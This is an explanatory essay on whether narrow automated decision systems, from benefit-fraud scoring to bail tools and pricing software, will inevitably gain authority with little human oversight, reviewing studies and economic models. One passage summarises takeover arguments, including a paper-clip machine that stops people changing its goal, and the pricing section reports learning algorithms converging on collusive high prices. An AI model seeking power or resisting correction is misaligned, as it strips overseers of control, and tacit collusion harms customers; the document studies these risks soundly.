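# The dumb-optimiser risk: whether narrow AI tools will inevitably be given power with little oversight

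## The claim and what "inevitable" could mean

The dumb-optimiser risk is that organisations will put simple automated systems in charge of important decisions with little oversight. These systems do one repeated task well without understanding it, so the risk differs from the better-known fear of machines cleverer than people. A stronger version of the claim is that this is inevitable, because such systems are too useful and too cheap for anyone to refuse.

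A program that ranks benefit claims by predicted fraud is an ordinary example. Suppose a welfare office receives 100,000 claims a year and has the staff to investigate 2,000 of them (figures in this example are invented). Its programmers mark which claims from the past several years investigators recorded as overpaid, then fit a formula that gives each new claim a score. The formula's objective is the measure they tune it to do well on, in this case the number of recorded overpayments among the 2,000 highest-scoring claims.

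The office wants to catch fraud, but nobody has a complete list of past frauds, so it uses recorded overpayment as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing people want. Fraud and overpayment overlap, but an honest claimant whose working hours change every week may also misreport her income and be overpaid. A formula fitted to overpayments will then give high scores to people with irregular hours. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, describe the general pattern as predicting one thing while hoping for another. Their example is a recommender system, which predicts clicks although its builders hope to identify preferences.

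The damage the gap does depends on what happens after the claims are scored. Suppose 600 of the 2,000 flagged claims are fraudulent and 1,400 are honest. If investigators only use the list to decide where to look first, the 1,400 honest claimants get a letter and perhaps an interview, but if the program stops all 2,000 payments at once, they lose their income. The difference is the program's authority, meaning the extent to which its output takes effect without anyone else deciding. Oversight is people's ability to notice, question and reverse what a system does in time for it to matter. Twenty officers who each check ten stopped claims a day will clear the list in ten working days. Four officers will need fifty, and the last claimant will have gone ten weeks without money even though a person eventually reviewed the case.

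A simple optimiser (or dumb optimiser) scores or chooses options to do well on one fixed measure, with no understanding of why anyone chose that measure. A fixed-rule system, such as one that cuts a benefit by a set fraction of reported earnings, applies a set formula and optimises nothing. In *If We Succeed* (2022), the computer scientist Stuart Russell lists tax calculation and the distribution of government benefits among the uses of software built from logical rules, and loan decisions and credit-card fraud detection among the uses of models that learn from data. In a 2018 Scientific American article, *Artificial Intelligence Will Serve Humans, Not Enslave Them*, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos similarly distinguishes ordinary algorithms, which execute a predefined series of steps, from AI algorithms, which have latitude in how they reach a goal that people set.

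The distinction between fixed rules and simple optimisers matters when something goes wrong. A person wrote the fixed rule, and critics who obtain it can read it, whereas a simple optimiser can fail through a pattern that nobody wrote down. But an organisation can give either kind of system authority and neglect to monitor it, so the failure of a fixed-rule system is good evidence about authority and oversight but no evidence about the dangers of optimising a proxy. Both kinds are automated decision systems, a term that covers any technical system that helps or replaces human decision-making. General-purpose AI, by contrast, is a model that can attempt many kinds of task from instructions, such as the large language models behind today's chatbots.

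### The argument in four premises

Put as a chain, the argument runs:

1. Simple optimisers are useful for tasks that an organisation repeats many times.
2. Usefulness, together with rivalry between organisations, spreads them into important roles.
3. Organisations thin out the oversight of these systems, because oversight costs money and time.
4. A system so placed does serious harm.

Few people dispute that narrow AI tools are useful. A 2015 essay on the blog Rough Type attributes much of AI's power to its mindlessness, since a computer calculates without fatigue, distraction or doubt. It is less clear whether usefulness is enough to make these tools spread. A contributor to the website Edge agreed that simple models beat people at many routine decisions, including fraud detection, but complained of a "stubborn reluctance" to let computers make them. If that reluctance is widespread, people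 may not hand decisions to a system even when it is clearly useful.

The second premise therefore depends on something overcoming reluctance, and the usual candidate is deployment pressure. This means the savings, competition or budget limits that make an organisation adopt a system sooner, or with less checking, than it otherwise would. Russell doubts that markets will sort good uses of AI from bad ones, and gives social externalities as one reason. An externality is a cost that falls on someone other than the party who made the decision. The claimant who goes ten weeks without money bears such a cost, which may never appear in the accounts of the office that saved sixteen salaries. Systems can also have important roles that don't look official. In *Algorithms That Change Us*, Bradley Murray quotes Russell's book *Human Compatible*, which says that the programs that choose what people see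 on social media "aren't particularly intelligent", yet directly influence billions of people.

Oversight can fail because an office employs too few reviewers, or because it employs plenty who approve whatever the program recommends. The premise as worded covers only the first failure, which is easier to spot. The second can result from automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it. Where this bias is strong, hiring more reviewers helps little.

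Ryan Calo, a law professor, gave an early example of possible harm in Popular Science's *The Looming Threat of Artificial Unintelligence* (2015). He imagined a lending algorithm that turned people down because they used a mainly African-American social network, without anyone intending it. Calo said the law often compensates victims by looking for someone at fault, and he worried that here there might be "a lot of victims without perpetrators".

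A chain of likely steps can still lead to an unlikely conclusion. Suppose someone gives the four premises probabilities of 0.95, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 for a particular kind of system in a particular role, each assuming that the earlier premises hold (the numbers are again invented). The product is about 0.32, so the whole sequence will probably not happen in that role. For the outcome to be "inevitable", every premise has to be close to certain, because the conclusion can't be more probable than the least probable premise.

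### Four readings of "inevitable"

People who call the outcome inevitable may have any of four claims in mind.

The most modest reading is that some simple optimisers with authority over important decisions will exist. A single documented case is enough to prove this, and Maryland may be one. Popular Science reported in 2015 that the state was using algorithms to determine which parolees needed closer supervision. People who dispute the larger argument can accept this reading, and it has little bearing on policy.

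A stronger claim is that such systems will be common in high-stakes roles. Individual cases can't establish this, because it depends on what share of the welfare offices, courts, hospitals and banks that could use a simple optimiser actually use one, and what share let its output take effect automatically. Surveys and public registers of automated decision systems can supply part of the answer. Cancelled purchases, abandoned pilots and systems that staff ignore are evidence against the claim, but they tend to attract less attention than scandals.

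Adding "with little oversight" makes the claim harder to test. An official's signature is very weak evidence that anyone checked a decision. Better evidence would be how many cases each reviewer handles, how long they spend on each, how often they overturn the system's decisions, and how long a wrong decision stands before someone reverses it. Even the overturn rate is ambiguous. If reviewers change 2 per cent of the decisions, the system may be right 98 per cent of the time, or the reviewers may be approving decisions without checking them properly. An auditor can distinguish the two by inserting cases with scores known to be wrong and counting how many the reviewers catch.

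The strongest reading is that these systems will cause grave harm. Supporting it requires comparing them with people doing the same job. If clerks working on hunches picked 2,000 claims and found only 300 frauds, they would have troubled 1,700 honest claimants, 300 more than the program in the example above. The program does worse than the clerks only if something else changes, for instance if the office lets it stop payments when the clerks could only open an inquiry. Such a change is plausible, but the claim needs evidence that it happened.

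The claim that some deployment will cause harm is also different from the claim that deployments in general will. If each of *n* separate deployments has a chance *p* of causing a grave harm in a given year, and the deployments are independent, the chance of at least one such harm is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With an invented *p* of 1 per cent and 500 deployments, that chance is about 99.3 per cent. Grave harm from at least one system can therefore be nearly certain even when each system is very unlikely to cause it. Independence is a strong assumption, since many offices may buy the same program. Shared faults make a year without any grave harm more likely than the formula gives, but they also make a bad year much worse.

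Popular Science called it "inevitable that autonomous algorithms will cause harm to humans". Its examples were mostly local, such as a worker injured by a robot or a family's savings lost on the stock market. If the claim is only that some harm will happen somewhere, it is hard to deny, and it applies equally to ordinary tools such as ladders. The same article warned of outrages with nobody to blame unless roboticists and lawmakers prepared for them, so even on its account the worst of the outcome depends on what people do.

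That condition points to a difficulty for all four readings. Something is inevitable only if no choice open to anyone would prevent it, and even a complete count of existing systems only records the choices people have made so far. Refusals and reversals are therefore stronger evidence than their number suggests. If one welfare office rejects or withdraws a ranking program while facing the same budget as the offices that kept it, then the budget did not force those offices to keep it.

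### Domingos, Bundy and Mitchell

Pedro Domingos gave the worry its best-known form. UW CSE's *Pedro Domingos and Dan Weld on the future of Artificial Intelligence* reports him saying in 2015 that people fear machines will get too smart and take over, but the trouble is that "they're too stupid and they've already taken over the world". The second half of the joke is about how widespread algorithms are. His book of the same year, *The Master Algorithm*, finds them in "every nook and cranny of civilization", including phones and cars. But saying that algorithms are widely used is a much weaker claim than saying they have authority.

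He also supports only part of the full argument. In his 2018 article for Scientific American, he warned that AI systems lack common sense and take instructions too literally, and he urged people not to become complacent and trust their future AI companions too much. Yet he thought AI was unlikely to turn against people, since it would always be an extension of them, and he welcomed more of it ("the more powerful we can make them, the better"). He assumed that people would be able to check whether a machine's results met their objectives, which contradicts the premise about thin oversight.

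Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, made a more careful case in *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (2017). He argued that intelligence has many dimensions and that AI systems score very high on a few of them and nowhere on the rest. The chess program Deep Blue, for example, could not move its own pieces. People who watch a machine beat a champion assume that it must be clever in other ways, so they trust it outside its competence, as when a diagnostic program is used on a disease it was never built to recognise. Unlike the third premise, this account attributes thin oversight to a false belief. Bundy proposed to correct that belief by giving designers a duty to build systems that detect when they are outside their limits and warn users. If the cause is cost instead, a warning will not help an office that has nobody to read it.

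Bundy thought such machines endangered individuals but not humanity, unless they were given the autonomy to unleash weapons of mass destruction. He believed this had nearly happened. The Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence plan of 1983, would have had to destroy Soviet missiles within seconds of launch, too fast for any person to intervene. Bundy and other computer scientists argued that a false alarm would probably start the war that the system was meant to prevent, and the plan was replaced by what he calls a saner programme. This counts against inevitability, because the plan was replaced despite high stakes and intense rivalry. However, Bundy had campaigned against the plan, and his account does not separate the effect of the argument from any other reasons officials had. J. Mark Bishop, of Goldsmiths, University of London, was more worried than Bundy about humanity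 as a whole. He doubted that computers would ever match all human faculties but thought they might still threaten our existence.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2019) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning*, an essay first published in the New York Times in November 2018, that the most dangerous thing about AI is that we will "trust them too much and give them too much autonomy" without full awareness of the systems' limits. She supported this with failures of the time, such as image-recognition programs that misclassified the contents of a living room after researchers inserted a small picture of an elephant. She also described commercial pressure on researchers to build narrow systems that work "well enough". This supports the second premise only indirectly, because the pressure she described is not on the organisations that buy the systems.

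The descriptions of AI in both essays are dated. When Mitchell returned to the subject in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026), she described chatbots that converse on seemingly any topic and AI systems that had won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Bundy's description of machines that can do only one thing no longer fits the leading systems. According to Mitchell, though, AI performance is still uneven, with excellent results on some problems and surprising failures on others that a person would consider similar. She now treats the uses of AI as something for society to decide collectively, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the outcome is already fixed.

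The worry about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, starts from the same fault but concerns machines that take power for themselves. Russell argues that catastrophe requires only a highly competent machine with an incompletely specified objective, and he quotes Alan Turing's expectation, in a 1951 lecture, that machines would at some stage take control. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives a six-premise argument that agents much more intelligent than people would have incentives to seek power over humans if their objectives were problematic. The standard example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper-clip machine, which, in the version in Reason's *How Artificial Stupidity Can Kill Us All*, turns the Earth into paper clips and prevents anyone from changing its goal. Journalists in 2015 used the same machine to illustrate stupidity,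 and Russell told a reporter for TimesLIVE's *The real threat computers pose is artificial stupidity, not intelligence* (2015) that it lacks a "background value structure". But preventing people from changing the goal takes great capability, which a program that ranks benefit claims does not have. All its power comes from the office that installed it, and the office can take that power back if someone there notices the harm and has a reason to act.

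## Why simple algorithms are useful for repeated decisions

People who make the same kind of judgement hundreds of times make it inconsistently. An admissions officer may give a weak test score more weight in the morning than in the afternoon, or mark down an average applicant because the previous one was brilliant. In American criminal courts, according to the economists Ludwig and Mullainathan, different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently. A formula applies the same weights to every case. The weights may be poor, but the formula avoids the errors that come from inconsistency. Since the 1950s, researchers have repeatedly found that this is enough to match or beat experts.

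### Formulas against experts

The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed the early evidence in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He compared clinical prediction, in which a trained person forms an overall impression from facts such as grades and test scores, with statistical prediction, in which a formula combines those facts. The formula generally did better. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) searched the literature and found no study in which clinical judgement had beaten a formula using the same information.

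That finding applies only when the person and the formula have the same facts, and those facts can be written as numbers. It doesn't cover cases where a doctor notices something the formula has no entry for.

Dawes's own data covered 111 psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon, whom the faculty rated on a five-point scale in 1969. He tried to predict the ratings from three facts known at admission: a test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college. When he used regression, the standard method of choosing the weights that best fit past outcomes, the correlation between his predictions and the ratings was 0.38 (1 would be perfect and 0 useless). The correlation for the admissions committee's assessments was 0.19, though Dawes could use only 23 of the students for that figure. When he weighted the three facts equally, the correlation for his predictions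 rose to 0.48.

An example with two applicants shows how equal weighting works. Dawes described one with a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, and another with 680 and 3.7. Suppose that their colleges score 4 and 5 on a scale of selectivity. Suppose also that the typical applicant has a test score of 650, grades of 3.5 and a college rated 4, with standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) of 50, 0.2 and 1. The college ratings, averages and spreads are invented. To standardise a fact, subtract the average and divide by the standard deviation:

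| | Test score | Grades | College | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant A | (750 − 650) / 50 = 2.0 | (3.3 − 3.5) / 0.2 = −1.0 | (4 − 4) / 1 = 0 | 1.0 |
| Applicant B | (680 − 650) / 50 = 0.6 | (3.7 − 3.5) / 0.2 = 1.0 | (5 − 4) / 1 = 1.0 | 2.6 |

B scores higher. Without standardising, A would win by 757.3 to 688.7, because test scores run into the hundreds and would outweigh everything else. People can also disagree a fair amount about the weights without changing the ranking. If the test score counts double, B still leads by 3.2 to 3.0, and A overtakes B only when the test score counts for more than that.

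Crude formulas do well in large part because their scores are not very sensitive to the exact weights. If two facts are uncorrelated, a score that doubles the weight of one and a score that doubles the weight of the other still have a correlation of 0.80. Regression weights can also reflect accidents in a small sample rather than real patterns. Dawes estimated that regression needs 15 or 20 past cases for each fact before its weights predict new cases better than equal weights do.

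He also compared several ways of choosing weights:

| What people tried to predict | The judges | A formula imitating the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis in 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| First-year grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
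| Faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

The second column of figures comes from formulas that researchers fitted to the judges' own predictions. These formulas predicted better than the judges did. Dawes and a colleague also drew thousands of sets of weights at random, fixing only whether each fact should count for or against, and these did about as well as the fitted formulas or better. This casts doubt on the explanation that the fitted formulas beat the judges because the judges had sound principles but applied them unevenly. Dawes had already reported the superiority of random formulas in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972). The judges mainly contributed knowledge of which facts mattered and in which direction.

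Experts are still essential for identifying what to look for, even when a formula is better at combining what they find. In one study that Dawes described, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each and then rated its overall severity. These ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that used the recorded features did.

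An equal-weight score counts as a fixed-rule system, because nobody adjusts its weights to fit a measured outcome, while a regression counts as a simple optimiser. Dawes's results therefore show that consistent formulas are useful more than they show that optimisation is. An organisation can often get much of the benefit from a rule short enough for anyone to read.

Dawes's best-known formula predicts marital happiness from how often a couple has sex minus how often they argue. Of 30 happy couples in one sample, 28 had sex more often than they argued, while all 12 unhappy couples argued more often. One woman in a later study decided to get a divorce after keeping count, and Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, warns that researchers should ask couples how happy they are before asking them to count.

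Critics reasonably complained that even the winning formulas were not very good. A dean told Dawes that the admissions formula was only twice as good as the committee, and that "twice nothing is nothing". Dawes replied that nobody had shown that the remaining variation in students' success was predictable. Success in graduate school depends on illness, love affairs and research groups that fall apart, none of which appear in an admissions file.

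Later reviews confirmed the direction of Meehl's result and gave a better estimate of its size. Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 studies in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* and concluded that the mechanical method was "almost invariably equal to or superior to" the clinical one. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that mechanical methods were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. The mechanical method was substantially more accurate in 33 to 47 per cent of studies, depending on the analysis, and the clinicians were in 6 to 16 per cent. Many of the other studies were close to ties, but a formula that only matches an expert is still attractive if it costs less.

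### The bail study

Most of those studies were small, and few involved people making decisions with immediate consequences. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared an algorithm with judges at bail hearings, using records of roughly 750,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. At each hearing, a judge decided whether the defendant would wait for trial at home or in jail. Under state law, judges were supposed to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to return to court, so the researchers trained their model to predict that. They used gradient-boosted decision trees, which add together many small trees of yes-or-no questions, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. The model's inputs were the current charge and the defendant's criminal record and age.

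The model was harder to test than to build, because the outcome is known only for defendants whom judges released. Suppose a man says in court that he plans to leave the state, and the judge jails him for that reason. The model's data include his charge and short criminal record but not the remark, so it compares him with released defendants who had similar charges and records, and rates him as safe. If there are many such defendants, the test will overstate how well the model would perform in court.

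The researchers got around part of the problem by comparing lenient judges with stricter ones. Cases reached judges more or less at random, and some judges released many more defendants than others. The researchers took the defendants released by lenient judges and had the model pick which of them to jail, starting with the highest predicted risk, until the share in jail matched that of a stricter judge. Everyone the model left free had actually been released, so court records showed whether they returned to court. The model's choices led to fewer missed court dates than the stricter judges' choices.

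The study's most quoted figures come from a further simulation covering all defendants. The model could reduce missed court appearances, which the study calls "crime", by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without more missed appearances. The simulation has to assume that defendants whom no judge released would have behaved much like released defendants with similar records. That assumption is plausible for many defendants but wrong for the man who announced his travel plans. No court ran the policy, so the figures are estimates of what a model could do with full authority.

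Judges may also care about things other than the outcome the model predicts, such as violence or racial disparities. Kleinberg and colleagues reported that the model could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while reducing racial disparities, but they could not check every aim a judge might have. A judge who releases a risky defendant because he is the only carer for two children has not necessarily made a mistake, though it would count as one by the model's measure.

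*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations. It compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that leniency did not count as inaccuracy. When overriding, 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than chance. The other 10 per cent beat it, apparently by making better use of information the algorithm lacked. Dawes's comparison left out this kind of advantage. A court that abolished overrides would become more accurate on average but lose the contribution of its best judges.

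Some tests of algorithms used in the courts have found a smaller advantage over people. COMPAS, a commercial tool for estimating the risk that a defendant will reoffend, made correct predictions 65 per cent of the time in a 2018 test by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid. Groups of untrained people recruited online got 62 per cent right from short descriptions of the same defendants. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* and got nearly the same result under the original conditions. But participants in the original experiment were told after every answer whether they were right, and judges don't get that feedback. The algorithms did better than people when the feedback was removed, and also when both had more information about each defendant.

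Even if COMPAS were a few points more accurate than untrained people, that would be a small benefit from such a complicated product. Dressel and Farid found that a linear formula using two facts was nearly as accurate as COMPAS, which had 137. *Psychological AI* describes an equally simple way to predict whether defendants will appear in court, which is to select a few facts, fit their weights by regression and round the weights. Rounding makes the weights less precise to avoid fitting chance patterns in the data, and Dawes's equal weights could outperform regression for the same reason.

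### Why volume favours automation

Building a system has a large fixed cost for data, programming and testing, but each decision it then makes costs almost nothing. A clerk costs little to set up, but takes about as long to process the ten-thousandth file as the first. If *F* is the fixed cost of the system, *h* the cost of a decision by a clerk and *m* the cost of one by the system, the system breaks even after *F* / (*h* − *m*) decisions.

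Suppose a program costs $600,000 to build and $1 per decision to run, while a clerk's decision costs $21 (all figures are invented). The program saves $20 per decision, so it breaks even after 30,000 decisions. The welfare office with 100,000 claims a year would recover its money in under four months. A small office with 3,000 claims a year would need ten years, and would probably have to replace the program before then.

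The small office can change this calculation by buying a program that someone else built. If ten such offices share the $600,000, they break even together in one year. The same logic makes it attractive to sell one product across a whole country, even where the local population differs from the one that supplied the data. (Language models, which incur a charge each time someone uses them, alter the balance between fixed and running costs.)

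This calculation leaves out accuracy. An office saves $20 on every decision even if its program is no more accurate than its clerks. It may save as much with a slightly less accurate program if the extra mistakes harm only people outside the office.

### The case against predicting individuals' futures

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) argues that systems that use machine learning to predict people's futures and then make decisions about them based on those predictions fail, as a class, to do what their developers promise. This class includes COMPAS, but not a hand-written rule for welfare eligibility or a program that copies how teachers grade essays.

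"Against Predictive Optimization" lists 47 potential uses of predictive algorithms, drawn from 387 articles, reports and web pages. The list is good evidence of the range of decisions people have tried to automate this way, such as whom to hire, which families to investigate for child maltreatment and whom to insure, but weaker evidence of how common the practice is, since a data-science contest or a suggestion in an academic paper could be enough for inclusion. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor, two of the paper's four authors, wrote that most of the applications used decades-old statistical techniques, mainly regression on small sets of hand-picked facts. They took this as a sign that adoption in high-stakes work is slow. Because the techniques are so simple, Dawes's formulas are also a fair model for many of the systems in use.

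Wang and colleagues raise seven objections, four of which mainly attack claims of accuracy:

- **The proxy differs from the goal.** Courts want to predict crime, but their data record arrests, which also depend on where the police patrol.
- **The new population differs from the old one.** Developers built one risk tool on a small sample of defendants in Ohio, and courts across the United States now use it. Another tool drew on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions, yet in some places that use it violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its data, so it leads courts to detain too many people.
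- **Some outcomes are hard for anyone to predict.** A person may commit a crime on the spur of the moment, and no record from the year before will show it.
- **People adapt.** COMPAS asks defendants whether they agree that some people must be "treated roughly", and a defendant can easily work out the better answer.

The objection about new populations also affects the cost calculation. A program is cheap for each office because many offices share its fixed cost, but sharing it this widely means using it in places unlike the one where its developers tested it. Retesting it in each place would restore some accuracy but use up some of the savings.

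A fifth objection concerns fairness. When two groups reoffend at different rates, a risk score that means the same thing in both will generally produce different error rates. In an invented example, a program labels 500 of 1,000 defendants high-risk in one group and 200 of 1,000 in another. In both groups, 60 per cent of those labelled high-risk reoffend, as do 20 per cent of those labelled low-risk. The program has therefore wrongly labelled as high-risk 200 of the 600 people in the first group who never reoffend (33 per cent), but only 80 of the 720 in the second (11 per cent). Unless the predictions become perfect or the groups stop differing, removing this gap requires letting the labels mean different things in each group. Human judges with the same imperfect information face this trade-off too, although they seldom state which option they have chosen.

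The sixth objection is that a fair system must let people challenge its decisions, and challenges cost money because somebody has to explain the decision, correct the data and hear the appeal. Upstart, a lending company that said its system decided 73 per cent of loans with no human involvement, used a model with more than 1,600 inputs, so a rejected borrower would struggle to find the one that was wrong. If one in ten of the $600,000 program's decisions leads to an extra appeal costing $100, the saving per decision falls from $20 to $10, and the break-even point doubles to 60,000 decisions. If one in five does, there is no saving and the program never pays for itself. An office can cheaply avoid this by making appeals difficult, but that harms everyone with a good case.

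The remaining objection is that even perfect predictions may not show which decision would help. A college may correctly predict that two students will drop out without knowing that one is failing mathematics and the other is moving to another city. Extra tutoring would help only the first. Decisions can also change the outcome being predicted. For example, setting a high bail sum can make a defendant more likely to reoffend.

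Kleinberg and others had argued in an earlier paper that many policy problems resemble the choice of whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying one doesn't affect the rain, so a good forecast is enough to make the decision. Wang and colleagues replied that they had found no real policy problem of this kind. Bail comes closer than most, since a defendant in jail cannot skip his court date. But a model that only sorts defendants into jail or release leaves out cheaper measures, such as helping people get to court.

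Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), who include all four critics, develop this point in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*. They argue that researchers should treat an automated decision system as a change of policy and study the decisions and outcomes that follow. By that standard, the 24.7 per cent in the bail study is an estimate of how well a model could rank defendants. To learn how using the model would affect a city, researchers would have to introduce it in some courts and compare them with courts left unchanged.

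All seven objections support a claim about legitimacy, meaning whether an institution has the right to decide this way at all. The public accepted these systems because developers promised accuracy, fairness and efficiency, so Wang and colleagues argue that a system which breaks those promises has lost its justification, and that developers should therefore have to show that a system avoids the seven flaws. In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, they say that these systems "fail on their own terms", whereas the 2023 draft called them presumptively illegitimate.

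Wang and colleagues' claim about legitimacy rests almost entirely on performance, so better performance could answer much of it. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that critics of automated decisions often invoke legitimacy without drawing on the political philosophy that defines it. It holds that we should settle whether a system should have power over people before asking whether it uses that power fairly. Wang and colleagues do touch on reasons of this more basic kind. For example, a court that buys a risk tool lets a private company make choices that belong to public officials, and making the tool more accurate would not give those choices back to the officials.

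Wang and colleagues' evidence for widespread failure is substantial but uneven. They checked eight prominent systems against each of the seven objections and found some support in all 56 combinations, though in many cases the support was partial or came from similar systems. They chose the eight partly because the decisions had severe consequences and the systems were well documented, so the results may not apply to the rest of the 47. Most of the objections also compare algorithms with their developers' claims, whereas Meehl, Dawes and Grove compared formulas with people. An algorithm can fall well short of its developers' claims and still make better decisions than an official would. Wang and colleagues accept that a flawed system might be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, would cause other serious harms. They suggest trying several alternatives first, including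 published eligibility rules and, for scarce college places, a lottery among everyone who meets the minimum standard.

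## How competition and tight budgets spread automated decisions

An organisation whose managers distrust a program may still let it make decisions, because a rival has done so or because the organisation can no longer pay the staff who used to make them. Competition and tight budgets are both forms of deployment pressure. For automated decisions to spread this way, at least one must be strong enough to overcome people's reluctance to let formulas decide.

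### Why two firms may both adopt

Suppose two lenders compete for the same borrowers, and each must decide whether to let a program approve loans with nobody checking its decisions. If neither adopts the program, each earns 10 (all payoffs here are invented). If only one adopts it, that lender can answer applicants within minutes and takes customers from its rival, so it earns 13 and the rival earns 6. If both adopt it, neither gains customers, both lose money on bad loans, and each earns 8.

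| One lender's earnings | Rival holds back | Rival adopts |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 10 | 6 |
| It adopts | 13 | 8 |
| It adopts and expects a penalty of 4 | 9 | 4 |

Without a penalty, a lender earns more by adopting whether its rival holds back (13 against 10) or adopts (8 against 6). Both lenders therefore adopt and earn 8, although both would prefer the 10 they had before. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A manager who understands the table still can't avoid this outcome by herself, because holding back while her rival adopts would cost her firm another 2. The race for speed in financial trading has a similar structure.

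Now suppose that a regulator has a 10 per cent chance of catching an adopter and fines it 40, which makes the expected penalty 4. If its rival holds back, a lender earns 9 by adopting and 10 by holding back. If its rival adopts, it earns 4 by adopting and 6 by holding back. Both lenders therefore hold back. The expected penalty has to exceed 3 for holding back to be a lender's best choice whatever its rival does. If it is between 2 and 3, each lender does best by doing the opposite of its rival, so one of them adopts. If the regulator loses staff and the chance of a fine drops to 4 per cent, the expected penalty falls to 1.6 and both lenders adopt again.

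Lenders that expect to compete for many years may hold back even without a regulator. Compared with holding back, adopting first gains a lender 3 in the first year but loses it 2 in every later year if its rival responds by adopting too. If the lender values a payoff next year at *d* times the same payoff this year, the later losses add up to 2*d* / (1 − *d*), which is more than 3 when *d* is above 0.6. A reasonably patient lender will therefore hold back if it expects its rival to adopt only in response. This works best with a few firms that can see what the others are doing.

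The table also shows only the lenders' payoffs. Competition that forces firms to cut prices often hurts them but usually helps their customers. If the program gives borrowers quick decisions and cheap loans, a penalty that stops both lenders from adopting it may do more harm than good. If it wrongly rejects thousands of people, the harm to them is an externality that the payoffs omit. So the game shows how firms can get stuck with a technology, but not that the technology is harmful.

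### Pricing algorithms in simulations

Economists have studied these questions most closely in markets where software sets prices. Sellers began adopting this software early. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a sample of more than 1,600 best-selling Amazon items in which over a third of vendors had automated their pricing by 2015.

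Calvano and colleagues wanted to know whether such programs could learn to keep prices high without anyone telling them to. They used Q-learning, a simple method in which a program learns by trial and error which action pays best in each situation. Each program had 15 prices to choose from and remembered only the prices that both firms had charged in the previous period. With two firms there are 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations, so each program kept a table of 225 × 15 = 3,375 cells. A cell holds an estimate of the long-run profit from charging a certain price in a certain situation. After each period, the program updates the cell it has just used:

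new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit this period + δ × best value available next period)

α sets how fast the program learns, and δ is the weight it gives to future profit, which was 0.95 in the main experiments. As an invented example, suppose a cell holds 100, α is 0.1, the period's profit is 6 and the best cell in the new situation holds 110. The cell's new value is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (6 + 0.95 × 110), or about 101. The programs picked prices at random at first, then increasingly chose the price with the highest value in the table.

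The researchers measured profits on a scale from 0, the profit competing firms would make if they met only once, to 100 per cent, the most they could make jointly. Across a wide range of settings, the programs ended up between 70 and 90 per cent. With four firms, they still reached 56 per cent.

High prices can also result from programs that have failed to learn, so Calvano and colleagues examined how these prices were sustained. When one program cut its price, the other cut its price too for a while, and then both gradually returned to the earlier level. This made a cut unprofitable over time, much as adopting first is unprofitable for a patient lender. The high profits largely disappeared when the researchers made this strategy useless. When the programs gave little weight to the future (δ = 0.35), the gain fell to 16 per cent, and rounding to the available prices could account for most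 of that.

These programs were simple optimisers with no concept of a competitor or a cartel. Their target was profit, which is what a firm wants, so the harm to customers didn't depend on a bad proxy for the firm's goal.

The simulations are weak evidence about real markets, though, because the programs learned slowly. In a typical setting they took about 850,000 periods to settle, which would be about eight years if they changed prices every five minutes. Prices began to rise long before that, and firms could train software in a simulation before using it. But when the researchers paired trained programs with new opponents, the gain dropped from 85 per cent to about 20 per cent, and the programs had to learn to coordinate again, which took less than a tenth of the original time. Calvano and colleagues also noted that coordination might be harder between different types of algorithm, which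 they had not tested.

### German petrol stations

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stations there have had to report every price change to a public authority since 2013. The government wanted to help drivers find cheap petrol, but the same data allow software to monitor every rival.

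The researchers didn't know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for abrupt changes in how each station set prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary by two of the researchers, lists four measures: how many times a day the station changed its price, how fast it reacted to competitors, how strongly it responded to crude oil prices, and how strongly it responded to local weather. The researchers counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed within four weeks. Most of the changes occurred in the summer of 2017.

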